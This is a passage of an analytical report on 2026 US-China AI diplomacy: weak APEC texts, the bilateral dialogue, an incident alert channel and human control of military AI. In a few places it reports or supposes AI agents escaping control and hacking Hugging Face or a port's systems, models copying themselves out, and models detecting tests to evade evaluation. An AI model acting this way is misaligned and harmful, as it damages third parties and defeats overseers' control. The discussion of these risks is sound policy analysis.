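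The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 combines all three aims. It calls for human control and a bigger voice for developing countries, and objects to disruption of the AI supply chain by "unilateral coercive measures", meaning chiefly American export controls. Beijing has never had to choose between these aims, and Xi's sentence to Trump didn't require it to. A proposal to open both countries' largest training runs to outside inspection would force a choice, because inspection would reduce the risk of losing control of AI but expose Chinese laboratories to foreigners. Neither president is reported to have proposed such inspections in Shenzhen.

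## How APEC agrees texts on AI and what they bind members to

On the day Trump spoke against regulation in the plenary, the leaders adopted two joint texts that deal with AI, and the United States joined both. Neither text creates legal duties, and both contain few commitments that a government could be shown to have broken. This is partly because of how APEC writes its texts.

### From the host's draft to the leaders

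The host starts the process by choosing the year's priorities. China invited APEC's senior officials, the diplomats who run the forum between summits, to Shenzhen on 11 and 12 December 2025, according to *APEC Korea 2025 Conclusion and APEC China 2026* (2025) by NCAPEC, an American business group. Scoop's *China Unveils APEC 2026 Theme And Priorities In Shenzhen* reports that China asked for continued support for the multilateral trading system and for technical standards that work across borders.

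Working groups and ministers then turn the priorities into drafts. The main meeting on AI in 2026 was the digital ministers' meeting in Chengdu on 23 July. Senior officials discussed the wider agenda for two days in Dalian in late August, according to APEC's *Senior Officials Push for Practical Outcomes as Economic Pressures Mount* (2026), and met again just before the summit. The foreign and trade ministers also held a joint meeting, and the leaders adopted the final texts.

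A member can object to a single sentence at any of these stages, and the others must then soften it, drop it or go without a document. In 2018, in Papua New Guinea, the leaders failed to agree on a declaration for the first time, after a dispute between the United States and China over wording on trade. A failure like that embarrasses the host most, so the host has a strong reason to concede in the last few days of negotiations.

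APEC's treatment of the World Trade Organization (WTO) shows how its texts are diluted. The 2025 declaration, unlike the one before it, mentioned neither multilateralism nor the WTO, and analysts cited by GDN Online thought this reflected Washington's views. China asked for the opposite at the start of its year as host, but the WTO's role was missing again in Shenzhen, according to the headline of *APEC Leaders Omit WTO Role in Declaration for 2nd Straight Year* (2026).

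### China's AI proposal and Chen Xu's "consensus"

In July, APEC members could still agree on fairly direct language about AI. The ministers in Chengdu acknowledged risks such as "the deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies" in the *2026 APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Statement* (2026). The next day, at a forum in the same city, members encouraged each other "to consider policies that address risks" in APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026). This is about as close as APEC came to endorsing regulation in 2026, and a government could comply by considering a policy without adopting it.

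China wanted the leaders to adopt a statement on AI too. On 16 November, two days before the summit, APEC was still describing it as a Chinese proposal, according to EconoTimes' *China's APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026). The statement would have encouraged the use of AI in health care, education and energy, and called for safe and trusted development and action on digital divides.

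The next day Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials' meetings, told reporters that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI. The headline of Stan (2026), *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*, presents this as an agreement on safety, but Stan notes that Chen gave no details of what members had agreed. In a Reuters report that AsiaOne published as *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026), Chen claimed a consensus "around AI-related issues" and separately listed safe deployment and responsible use among the subjects of "in-depth discussions". These remarks do not show that members agreed on either subject.

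Carlos Kuriyama, who directs APEC's policy support unit, said that the American delegation was working with others on shared wording but that delegations had not yet finalised the statement (EconoTimes' *APEC Delegates Press for Summit Statement Amid U.S.-China Trade Strains* (2026)). Chen had good reason to sound confident, because he was speaking for a host that had publicly asked for a "Shenzhen declaration" with tangible results on AI (EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders' Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026)).

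### What the leaders adopted

APEC's website lists the main text as the *2026 APEC Leaders' Declaration* (APEC, 2026). The copy on a Chinese embassy's website has a more modest title, *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (APEC, 2026). China had asked for a declaration, so "Outlook" may have been a concession, though it is unclear to whom.

The United States could have blocked the text but did not. The columnist Gurjit Singh, who was otherwise unimpressed by the summit's results, thought it "creditable" that all 21 members took part and adopted the text (Singh, 2026, in *Shenzhen APEC*). Three other documents covered trade, connectivity and innovation. The *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies* (APEC, 2026), which covers innovation, is the one most likely to have developed from China's AI proposal, and it is mainly about jobs.

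In the Outlook's passage on innovation, the leaders "encourage economies to address potential risks such as data breaches, online scams" and the malicious misuse of technology. They also promise to support "human-centric innovation, responsible approaches" and wide adoption. These are the Outlook's operative words on AI risk, and the leaders describe the document as following "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building principles".

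Between them, the Outlook and the jobs statement include most of what China had proposed on the use of AI, covering health care, education, energy and digital divides. The call for safe and trusted development does not appear in that form. The word "safety" appears once in the jobs statement, in "occupational safety and health". Neither the statement nor the Outlook's innovation passage mentions human control of AI, which Xi raised with Trump the same day.

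### The missing word "AI"

In that passage of the Outlook, the term "AI" appears only in the name of an earlier document, the APEC AI Initiative that the leaders adopted at Gyeongju in 2025. The same is true of the whole jobs statement. Elsewhere the drafters wrote "digital and emerging technologies", sometimes in places where the phrase hardly makes sense. Comparing the Shenzhen texts with earlier APEC texts suggests that somebody replaced the term fairly mechanically:

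| Earlier APEC wording | Shenzhen wording |
|---|---|
| "foundational AI knowledge" (2025) | "foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge" |
| "navigate the AI transition" (2025) | "navigating the digital and emerging technologies transition" |
| "misuse of AI and other emerging technologies" (July 2026) | "misuse of digital and emerging technologies" |

Trump's order of 29 September probably explains the change in wording, though the texts give no reason for it. APEC members used "AI" freely in July. By November the order required the US diplomats who negotiate at APEC to write "super intelligence" instead, a term that China had not adopted. "Digital and emerging technologies" let both sides avoid a dispute over the term. The 2025 Initiative kept its name, which is consistent with this explanation because the order did not change the titles of existing documents.

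People who set out to write about technology in general would be unlikely to come up with "digital and emerging technologies literacy", though it's possible that members simply wanted a text that covered more than AI.

The Chinese version, which 川观新闻's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026) republished from Xinhua, does name artificial intelligence "and other emerging technologies" in its clause on malicious misuse, as the ministers did in July. APEC works in English, so the delegations presumably settled on the English wording. The Chinese version may preserve an earlier draft, or officials in Beijing may have wanted readers at home to see AI mentioned.

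If this explanation is right, the missing word is weak evidence of how willing members were to deal with AI. The loss of "safe and trusted" is better evidence that the text was weakened, but nobody has published the drafts, and members other than the United States could have objected to the phrase.

### Compared with Gyeongju in 2025

A year earlier, APEC issued a separate document on AI, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiative (2026-2030)* (2025), which aims to spread AI successfully through members' economies, build skills at all levels and attract investment in infrastructure such as data centres. The leaders of all 21 members also issued a general declaration, as *APEC Leaders Issue Gyeongju Declaration* (2025) records. Near its start, they wrote that AI and demographic change "carry profound and long-term implications" for their economies. The matching paragraph from Shenzhen mentions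 "technological breakthroughs" only as a source of growth.

The most common verb in the Initiative is "encourage", which appears ten times, counting "encouraged". Leaders also "promote", "support", "share" and "explore". They encourage each member to carry out a voluntary review of how ready it is for AI. They acknowledge members' "different approaches to their respective AI policies", so a member with strict AI laws and one with none can both say they are following the Initiative.

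Its most concrete item is a new Asia-Pacific AI Center, which the other leaders only "acknowledge". South Korea decided to set up the center and will fund and run it alone.

The jobs statement from Shenzhen is slightly firmer in places. The leaders promise that "We will protect the rights of workers", without softening "protect" with "encourage". But they do not say which rights they will protect, or against what. It is unclear whether an employer that replaces half its staff with AI agents would be violating this promise, and nobody is responsible for deciding.

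APEC monitors both texts in a limited sense. Its digital economy and telecommunications groups review progress on the Initiative at a joint meeting every year, with a final review in 2030. Its human resources group is in charge of the jobs statement, and senior officials include progress on it in an annual report. These reviews can show that a member ran a training course, but not that it broke a commitment, because the texts set no targets. The Initiative describes the reviews as a way to share information about activities.

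Voluntary texts can be more specific than these. In 2012, APEC leaders agreed on a list of 54 environmental goods, such as solar panels and wind turbines, and promised to cut tariffs on them to 5% or less by the end of 2015. That promise was also non-binding, but anyone could check whether a country had kept it by looking up its tariffs. Neither AI text has a similar commitment, such as a promise that every member will publish its safety tests of the most capable models by a certain date.

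Texts without numbers can still matter over time, because officials who meet every year learn about each other's policies and sometimes copy them. Kuriyama pointed out that earlier APEC work had helped to start a large trans-Pacific trade agreement. But the process is slow. The proposed regional free trade area has been on APEC's agenda for 20 years, and in Shenzhen the leaders were still promising to work on it.

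### What the United States offered instead

Washington has put more effort into selling AI to the region than into writing texts about it. At APEC meetings in southern China in February 2026, Washington's senior official for the forum, Casey Mace, described a new American fund, worth $20 million, for helping partner economies adopt American AI. Reuters' *US pushes AI funding, fisheries tech at APEC amid China rivalry* (2026) presents the fund as part of an effort to counter Chinese influence. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that China's "vision for AI governance seeks to enable authoritarian repression". China has rejected similar accusations before.

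The fund is as large as the sum Xi later pledged to APEC, and both are tiny by the standards of the AI industry. The larger American offer is the SI exports programme, through which the government helps American companies sell AI systems abroad. The deals that 楊 describes went to three APEC members:

- In the Philippines, the defence department's $37 million contract is meant to help its forces work with the American military. The department is also spending $63 million to modernise its cloud computing so that it can run AI.
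- In Malaysia, the United States plans to develop a "sovereign" cloud for the government, which normally means one that keeps a country's data under its own control.
- In Brunei, the American company Vertiv has taken on the data centre project, which is for the national network operator.

These arrangements may shape AI in the region more than anything the leaders adopted. Contracts set prices and delivery dates, and a customer that has built its defence cloud around one country's technology can't easily switch to another's. The arrangements don't seem to require political loyalty, though, since Brunei had joined the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization in July.

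The July 2025 executive order behind the US policy of exporting AI aims to have American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide, as quoted by Reuters. Trump's administration therefore wants other countries to follow a common approach to AI, as long as that approach is American. This makes his speech look more like an objection to who writes the rules than to common rules, which gives some support to the "globalist" version of his words.

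### Whether the texts conflict with Trump's speech

If Trump opposed "robust" regulation, the Shenzhen texts hardly conflict with his position, because they are far too weak to count as robust. Leaders encourage each other to address online scams, which does not amount to controlling AI, and nothing in the texts could stifle a company. The texts also promise a "market-oriented and innovation-driven" environment, a phrase that could have come from an American speech. Their phrase "responsible approaches" is consistent with Trump's remark about managing the "bad elements" carefully.

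The "globalist" version fits a little less well, because 21 governments adopted a common text and China hosted the talks. The US delegation helped write that text rather than blocking it, which suggests the administration will accept international language on AI as long as it's voluntary and leaves each government's policies alone.

The text doesn't show which word Trump used. Officials had done most of the drafting before he spoke, and he may never have read the final version. Almost every mention of "AI" was gone from it, so his staff could also have told him, more or less truthfully, that it wasn't about AI.

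China's proposal, as APEC described it on 16 November, contained no binding obligations, such as a common duty to test advanced models before release, so it created no real conflict. Trump told the plenary "we won't allow that to happen", but no APEC text under discussion would have imposed the strict regulation he was rejecting.

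## The direct US-China talks on AI risks

China got very little about AI safety into the APEC texts, but it could also raise the subject directly with the US. Chinese and American officials have been discussing AI risks since September 2026 and have agreed in principle to warn each other of serious AI incidents. After the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also announced an agreement about AI in warfare, which is missing from the Chinese account of the meeting.

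### Earlier talks and the nuclear understanding of 2024

The two governments had already agreed to official talks on AI in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. The American side called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese side "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Neither description includes a result. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes "modest".

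The main achievement came that November in Lima, where President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their readouts. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of the 2026 talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

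The understanding is narrow, covering the decision to launch but not the software that detects incoming missiles or recommends targets. A president could still personally order a launch because of a false alarm from an AI system. It also has no inspections, and it probably required no changes, since neither country was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles.

The Geneva channel ended after Trump returned to office, and the Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. A senior director at the National Security Council and an acting special envoy from the State Department had led the American side, and the envoy's position disappeared too.

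### New York and Washington, September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to new government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said in a statement on the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. In early September, Laurie Chen reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) that Bessent would lead the American side. The talks would be the first official ones of Trump's second term to deal only with AI.

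The talks covered tariffs as well as AI. Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Xinhua reported only that they had discussed issues "relating to AI". The talks did not cover chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

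China's commerce ministry later called the New York session the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). Economic officials were therefore doing work that diplomats and security staff had done in Geneva. This helps because Bessent and He already meet regularly and have direct access to their presidents, but it also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. In August 2022, China suspended military talks with the United States, including those on safety at sea, over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. A new round of tariffs could similarly end the AI talks.

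Trump's public comments that week gave little sign of a deal. On 24 September he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also." He also wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice, which prosecutes people after something has gone wrong. Hours later Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control, which was not quite the position Trump had attributed to China. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts Trump's public refusal with the private talks. It also reports that he told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which makes it more likely that he said "globalist" in Shenzhen too.

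The leaders nevertheless agreed on both the SI Dialogue, a series of talks on AI risks and benefits, and the incident channel, a line for warning each other. The American text is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Berkowitz describes and partly quotes its passages on AI. The Chinese text is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which covers AI in its seventh item.

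| Washington summit | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | By November | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
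| Name for the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The two accounts match so closely in the first four rows that officials almost certainly negotiated the wording together, and each side then inserted its own name for the technology. The fifth row gives reason for caution about the American account, because the White House reported an agreement on terminology that Beijing then described only as respect for an American choice.

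Beijing also made clear that it did not see the SI Dialogue as a replacement for global rules. A reporter said the new arrangement was closer to the model Washington advocates, and asked whether China had changed its stance and whether the talks were a sufficient framework for global AI governance. The foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China would also talk to Washington (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)).

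### The exchange due in November

*U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) appeared in Axios on 3 October, a week after both governments had announced the incident channel. The headline may describe the channel as a future proposal because Bessent recorded the accompanying interview before the announcement. More likely, the leaders had agreed to have a channel and left its design for later.

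Bessent described the plans in more detail on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. Testers might check, for example, whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Bessent did not say which tests the governments would share. He also gave no start date for the incident channel and no details of how it would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

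The promised November exchange probably did not take place. Neither government seems to have announced one by early December, whereas the commerce ministry had publicized the New York session within four days. The silence probably means that officials did not meet or had nothing to show for it. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the SI Dialogue, and the two governments could count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. That would be generous, since Trump and Xi had an hour for everything, including trade and Taiwan, and could hardly have compared methods for testing AI models.

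### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The White House does not appear to have published a readout of the Shenzhen meeting. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), which lists super intelligence among its subjects, promotes an interview Trump gave to Fox News from the city. The main American account of what the leaders agreed on AI is therefore what Bessent told CNBC on 20 November, after he returned. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of his remarks. The Chinese account is Xinhua's readout.

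| Shenzhen summit | Bessent, 20 November | Chinese readout, 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans "always" involved in military decisions that SI makes | AI "always remains under human control" |
| Military use | SI not to be autonomous in "major military actions" | Not mentioned |
| Who said it | Trump and Xi agreed | Xi said the two countries should do it |
| Trump's position on AI | He agreed | Not mentioned |

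Chinese officials had no obvious reason to hide such an agreement. They had published the Lima agreement, and a promise by Trump to keep humans in control would have been a success for Xi. The readout uses the word "agreed" elsewhere, about drawing up an action plan for the wider relationship, so its drafters recorded an agreement when they thought they had one.

Bessent could still be right. He seems to have been in the meeting, because he also told CNBC that another subject did not come up. China says little in public about how its armed forces use AI, and its officials may have preferred a general phrase. But Trump's post about "China's position" and the White House's claim about terminology show that this administration sometimes reports more Chinese agreement than Beijing will confirm. The most plausible explanation is that Xi raised human control in general terms, Trump said something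 favourable, perhaps about weapons, and Bessent described the exchange as an agreement. Both sides may be sincere about such a spoken understanding, but nobody could settle a later argument about what it meant.

Bessent's own versions of the agreement also differ in scope. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, then that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Suppose a general orders an invasion and leaves an AI system to choose every target for the next month. The general has complied with the last version, because a human was involved in starting the operation, but has broken the first if nobody approves the targets. A ship's automatic defences, which shoot at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot, might also break the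 first version but would probably comply with the other two.

"Involved" is also a weak word, because it could describe an officer who studies the evidence and can refuse to fire, or one who has four seconds to press a button. The Lima understanding is clearer because using a nuclear weapon is a single, recognisable decision. Countries have spent years on similar questions of definition in separate United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

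If the Shenzhen agreement exists, it is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Trump's plenary speech. On the day he opposed "anything" to control SI, he would also have agreed with a foreign leader that armed forces should not let it act alone in major operations. But the agreement would restrict militaries rather than companies, and Trump was mostly defending an industry.

### How the incident channel would work

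The published texts commit the two governments to having an incident channel but include very little about how to use it. A hypothetical case shows how much the governments would have to improvise.

Suppose a company in California runs several hundred AI agents in a hacking test and accidentally leaves them with access to the internet. Overnight, the agents break into the servers of a logistics firm in Ningbo, copy its passwords and start to move into the computers that schedule ships at the port. Chinese engineers see a skilled attack from American addresses on important infrastructure, which looks just like the work of a hostile government.

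This is plausible. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Roytburg reports that Hugging Face's defenders first tried closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests, so the defenders used an open Chinese model to fight the attack.

The Chinese authorities may well learn of an incident involving a California company's model before the company does. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required most network operators to report a serious cyber incident to the authorities within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. EconoTimes describes the planned alerts as covering incidents that involve "each country's" models, so Washington would presumably have to send the alert in this case. It is undefined whether Beijing could use the channel first to ask what was happening.

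The phrase "each country's" models is also undefined. Ownership is clear in this case, but anyone can download an open model and run it elsewhere. If a company in Singapore had caused the break-in with a Chinese model on rented American servers, both governments could reasonably say the incident was somebody else's.

The company must then tell the US government before the government can tell China. The incident channel is an agreement between two governments, and the published texts don't put any duty on companies or name an agency for them to call. American law does not clearly fill the gap. California, for instance, normally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the report goes to the state. A company that expects lawsuits might also want its lawyers to review the facts before anyone shares that information with Beijing.

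Officials in Washington next have to decide whether this counts as an incident. Berkowitz points out that neither the threshold for a notice nor its content is clear. Bessent has spoken of "serious" incidents and, in September, of ones that could affect national security. A stopped port would probably qualify, but copied passwords at a logistics firm might not. The texts also do not cover near misses or accidents with no foreign victim. A model that copies itself out of its developer's systems would be such an accident, and a much stronger sign of lost control than a clumsy break-in. Deliberate attacks are another gap, since neither government is likely to report attacks by its own spies.

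The texts do not specify which office in either country would send or receive an alert. Bessent negotiated the channel, but the Treasury would be an unusual office to handle an urgent call about a hacked port. Some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", Berkowitz reports. The actual line between Washington and Moscow was a teletype, partly because written messages are harder to misunderstand, and operators staffed it at all hours. China and the United States have not said whether theirs will be a telephone number, a secure message system or a list of email addresses. They also plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, and it is unclear which line they would use if AI agents broke into a naval base.

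The speed and content of the alert are also undecided. EconoTimes mentions "prompt" notices but no deadline, and AI agents can do a lot of damage in an hour. A useful first message would include the addresses the agents were using, an assurance that no government had ordered the attack, and whether the company could stop it. It could leave out how the agents got in, which the company and American intelligence agencies would both want to keep secret. Nothing published requires Washington to help clean up, or Beijing to keep the message secret or refrain from retaliating.

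The United States and the Soviet Union were more precise in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. Each also promised to try to make its own weapon harmless if one was involved. An AI incident is harder to define than a nuclear explosion, but the United States and China could at least agree on a few examples.

### Whether such talks reduce danger

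The best argument for the talks is the confusion in Ningbo. A government under attack has to guess whether it faces an accident or an act of war, and a quick, credible explanation could prevent retaliation. Such communication requires little goodwill. Edelman, a participant in the unofficial AI dialogue between Tsinghua University and Brookings, a research institute in Washington, described the setting in an interview with Brookings (2026) as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Teng, a Chinese expert, made a similar case in China Daily, pointing out that Washington and Moscow cooperated to reduce nuclear risks while competing fiercely. Teng would limit cooperation to shared concerns such as AI-enabled crime, attacks by non-state groups and the safety testing of models.

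In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren look at the maritime agreement under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. They conclude that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides get something useful from them. The incident channel is narrow enough, but the SI Dialogue's subject, "risks and benefits", is much broader, and the dialogue may already have missed its second meeting.

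Critics can answer that crisis lines between the two countries tend to fail in a crisis. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, US officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In both cases Beijing seems to have wanted to settle its position before talking. An AI incident might be easier because the government at fault would be calling to explain itself rather than to complain, but an official who fears blame for taking the call will still not answer.

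A more basic objection is that neither government can check what the other tells it. Either government could hide an accident at one of its laboratories. Worse, it could attack on purpose and then use the channel to blame runaway software. But engineers in Ningbo could compare the American explanation with their own records of the break-in. If Washington said the company had shut down its agents at noon and the attack went on until evening, they would know the explanation was false. The excuse would also quickly become less believable if a government kept using it.

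Secret accidents are harder to deal with. If a model escapes its developer's control but harms nobody abroad, the other government has no records to compare. This seriously limits the channel, but the other government would know no more without it.

The military agreement is much harder to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell whether a drone needs human approval, because a software update could remove that requirement overnight. A victim wouldn't have useful records either, since a missile looks the same whether a person or a machine chose its target. The claimed promise might still influence how each country's officers train and what they buy, but neither side could safely rely on it in a war.

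Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council in September that countries should begin with small agreements that all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They should then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. The US and China have started with the alerts. This order is politically easier because a basic alert can work without verification, which would mean letting foreigners examine valuable models.

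Sharing methods for testing models also requires less trust than it seems to. If Chinese researchers receive a good test for dangerous behaviour, they can run it on their own models and see whether it works, without relying on what the Americans say about it. But some tests are risky to share. A test of whether a model can attack a power grid contains a fair amount of information about how to do so, and knowing exactly how someone tests for deception could help a developer train a model to pass. The governments would probably have to start with general methods and keep the most sensitive test questions to themselves.

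Public remarks by the officials who run the talks could also undermine them. In the CNBC interview where he announced the agreement on military AI, Bessent also said that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Even if he is right about the attacks, a Chinese official who heard this could reasonably wonder whether an honest report of an accident would bring help or be used to argue for more restrictions on China.

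## The US record on international AI rules, 2025 to 2026

Most of what Trump said about AI in Shenzhen repeated his remarks at the United Nations in September. His administration had been rejecting international AI rules since its fourth week in office. But in Delhi in February 2026, the United States endorsed a global declaration on AI the day after the head of its delegation "totally" rejected global governance of the technology.

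### Paris, February 2025

The AI Action Summit in Paris was the third in a series of government summits on AI that began in Britain in 2023. More than 50 countries signed its closing statement, including India and eleven of APEC's 21 members, China among them. The United States and Britain did not sign (Krishnamurthy, 2025, *AI Action Summit*).

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) imposed no duties on companies and would have been hard for anyone to violate. The signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". On governance, they mainly repeated a commitment to set up an independent UN scientific panel and a yearly UN dialogue between governments. They also mentioned gender equality, market concentration and the environment, causes the new Trump administration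 did not want to promote.

The best guide to the American refusal is Vance's speech at the summit. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. Britain, by contrast, stayed out partly because the statement did too little. Its government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

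### The UN panel and the Security Council

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight* calls the members' endorsement unanimous, but the Assembly often adopts resolutions without a vote, so this may only mean that the United States did not object. Neither body can issue orders. The panel's 40 experts write reports, and governments use the dialogue to exchange views.

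A month later, the Security Council held a debate on AI. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the debate, records Guterres's call for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and for a binding ban, by 2026, on weapons that kill without human control. Panama wanted an international framework for developing and deploying AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chairs an international report on AI safety, supported "red lines" that no developer may cross, and technology to check that countries respect them.

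Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, replied that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He called worry about "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation. As an alternative to centralized control, he offered allies American technology to build their own AI systems. The Council had no resolution to vote on that day.

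Trump had been more open to international oversight the day before, at least for biological weapons. He told the General Assembly that his administration would lead work on an AI system to verify that countries respect the treaty banning them, adding, "Hopefully the UN can play a constructive role" (dwkcommentaries' *President Trump Addresses the United Nations*). The proposal did not include inspection of AI itself, but it did call for international verification, which is more than the Paris signatories had asked for.

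In mid-February 2026, the General Assembly approved the scientific panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. This vote is perhaps the most revealing item in the record, because the panel's scientists only write reports, which is very far from "robust" regulation.

### Delhi, February 2026

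About a week later, Kratsios led the American delegation to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said on 20 February, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He added that AI couldn't lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control".

The next day, the United States and China both endorsed the summit's declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported endorsements from 86 countries and two international organisations. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported endorsements from 89 countries and the European Union. The number of countries probably rose because some governments signed late.

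Kratsios must have known roughly what the declaration would say, because EU officials were circulating a revised draft ten days before he spoke (Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026)). The final text has seven themes, including skills, science, economic growth and wider access to AI. It contains no concrete commitments and points to voluntary projects, such as pooling research capabilities across countries. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) interpreted the American signature as a sign of a wider shift toward voluntary safety measures.

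His speech and the signature are compatible if "governance" means giving somebody authority, because nobody was given any in Delhi. The United States also got something it wanted when India used the summit to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains that already included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### New York, September 2026

At the next General Assembly, AI came up in 128 of 194 national statements, up from just five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The UN's scientific panel had just published a brief on the escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face. Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026)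 notes that neither the United States nor China supported them. Although only China had signed the Paris statement, the two governments' positions on binding limits for the most advanced AI were closer than their speeches suggest.

Trump's address on 22 September contained an earlier form of most of the Shenzhen passage. He rejected a "globalist scheme" and said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". He also urged caution, calling the technology "actually amazing, but we have to be careful" (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). His November remark about "bad elements", which some people heard as a softening, was therefore not his first expression of caution.

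He also claimed, in an argument that does not appear in the quotations from Shenzhen, that the people who now say AI will kill everyone are the same people who once said "we'll all be dead in 12 years because of global warming". *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) traces the 12-year figure to a 2018 UN report on the danger of passing 1.5 degrees of warming. That report did not predict that everyone would be dead by 2030. The best-known people warning about AI in New York that week were Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies and aren't known for climate forecasts.

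Altman and Kratsios both spoke at the Security Council the next day, at a meeting France had called on the risks of the most advanced models. Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Kratsios answered that such worries were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He allowed for international dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance". He now mostly disputed the remedy, whereas a year earlier he had dismissed the risk itself as an ideological fixation.

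In a post on 24 September, Trump wrote about leaving AI "exactly where it is". The week before, he had said that the United States already had the means to regulate and prosecute AI companies, according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). So he was defending the existing American arrangements, which he controls, against additions from elsewhere, rather than opposing all rules. But his government did make changes within days of the post, agreeing with China on the SI Dialogue and the incident channel.

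### Autonomous weapons, November 2026

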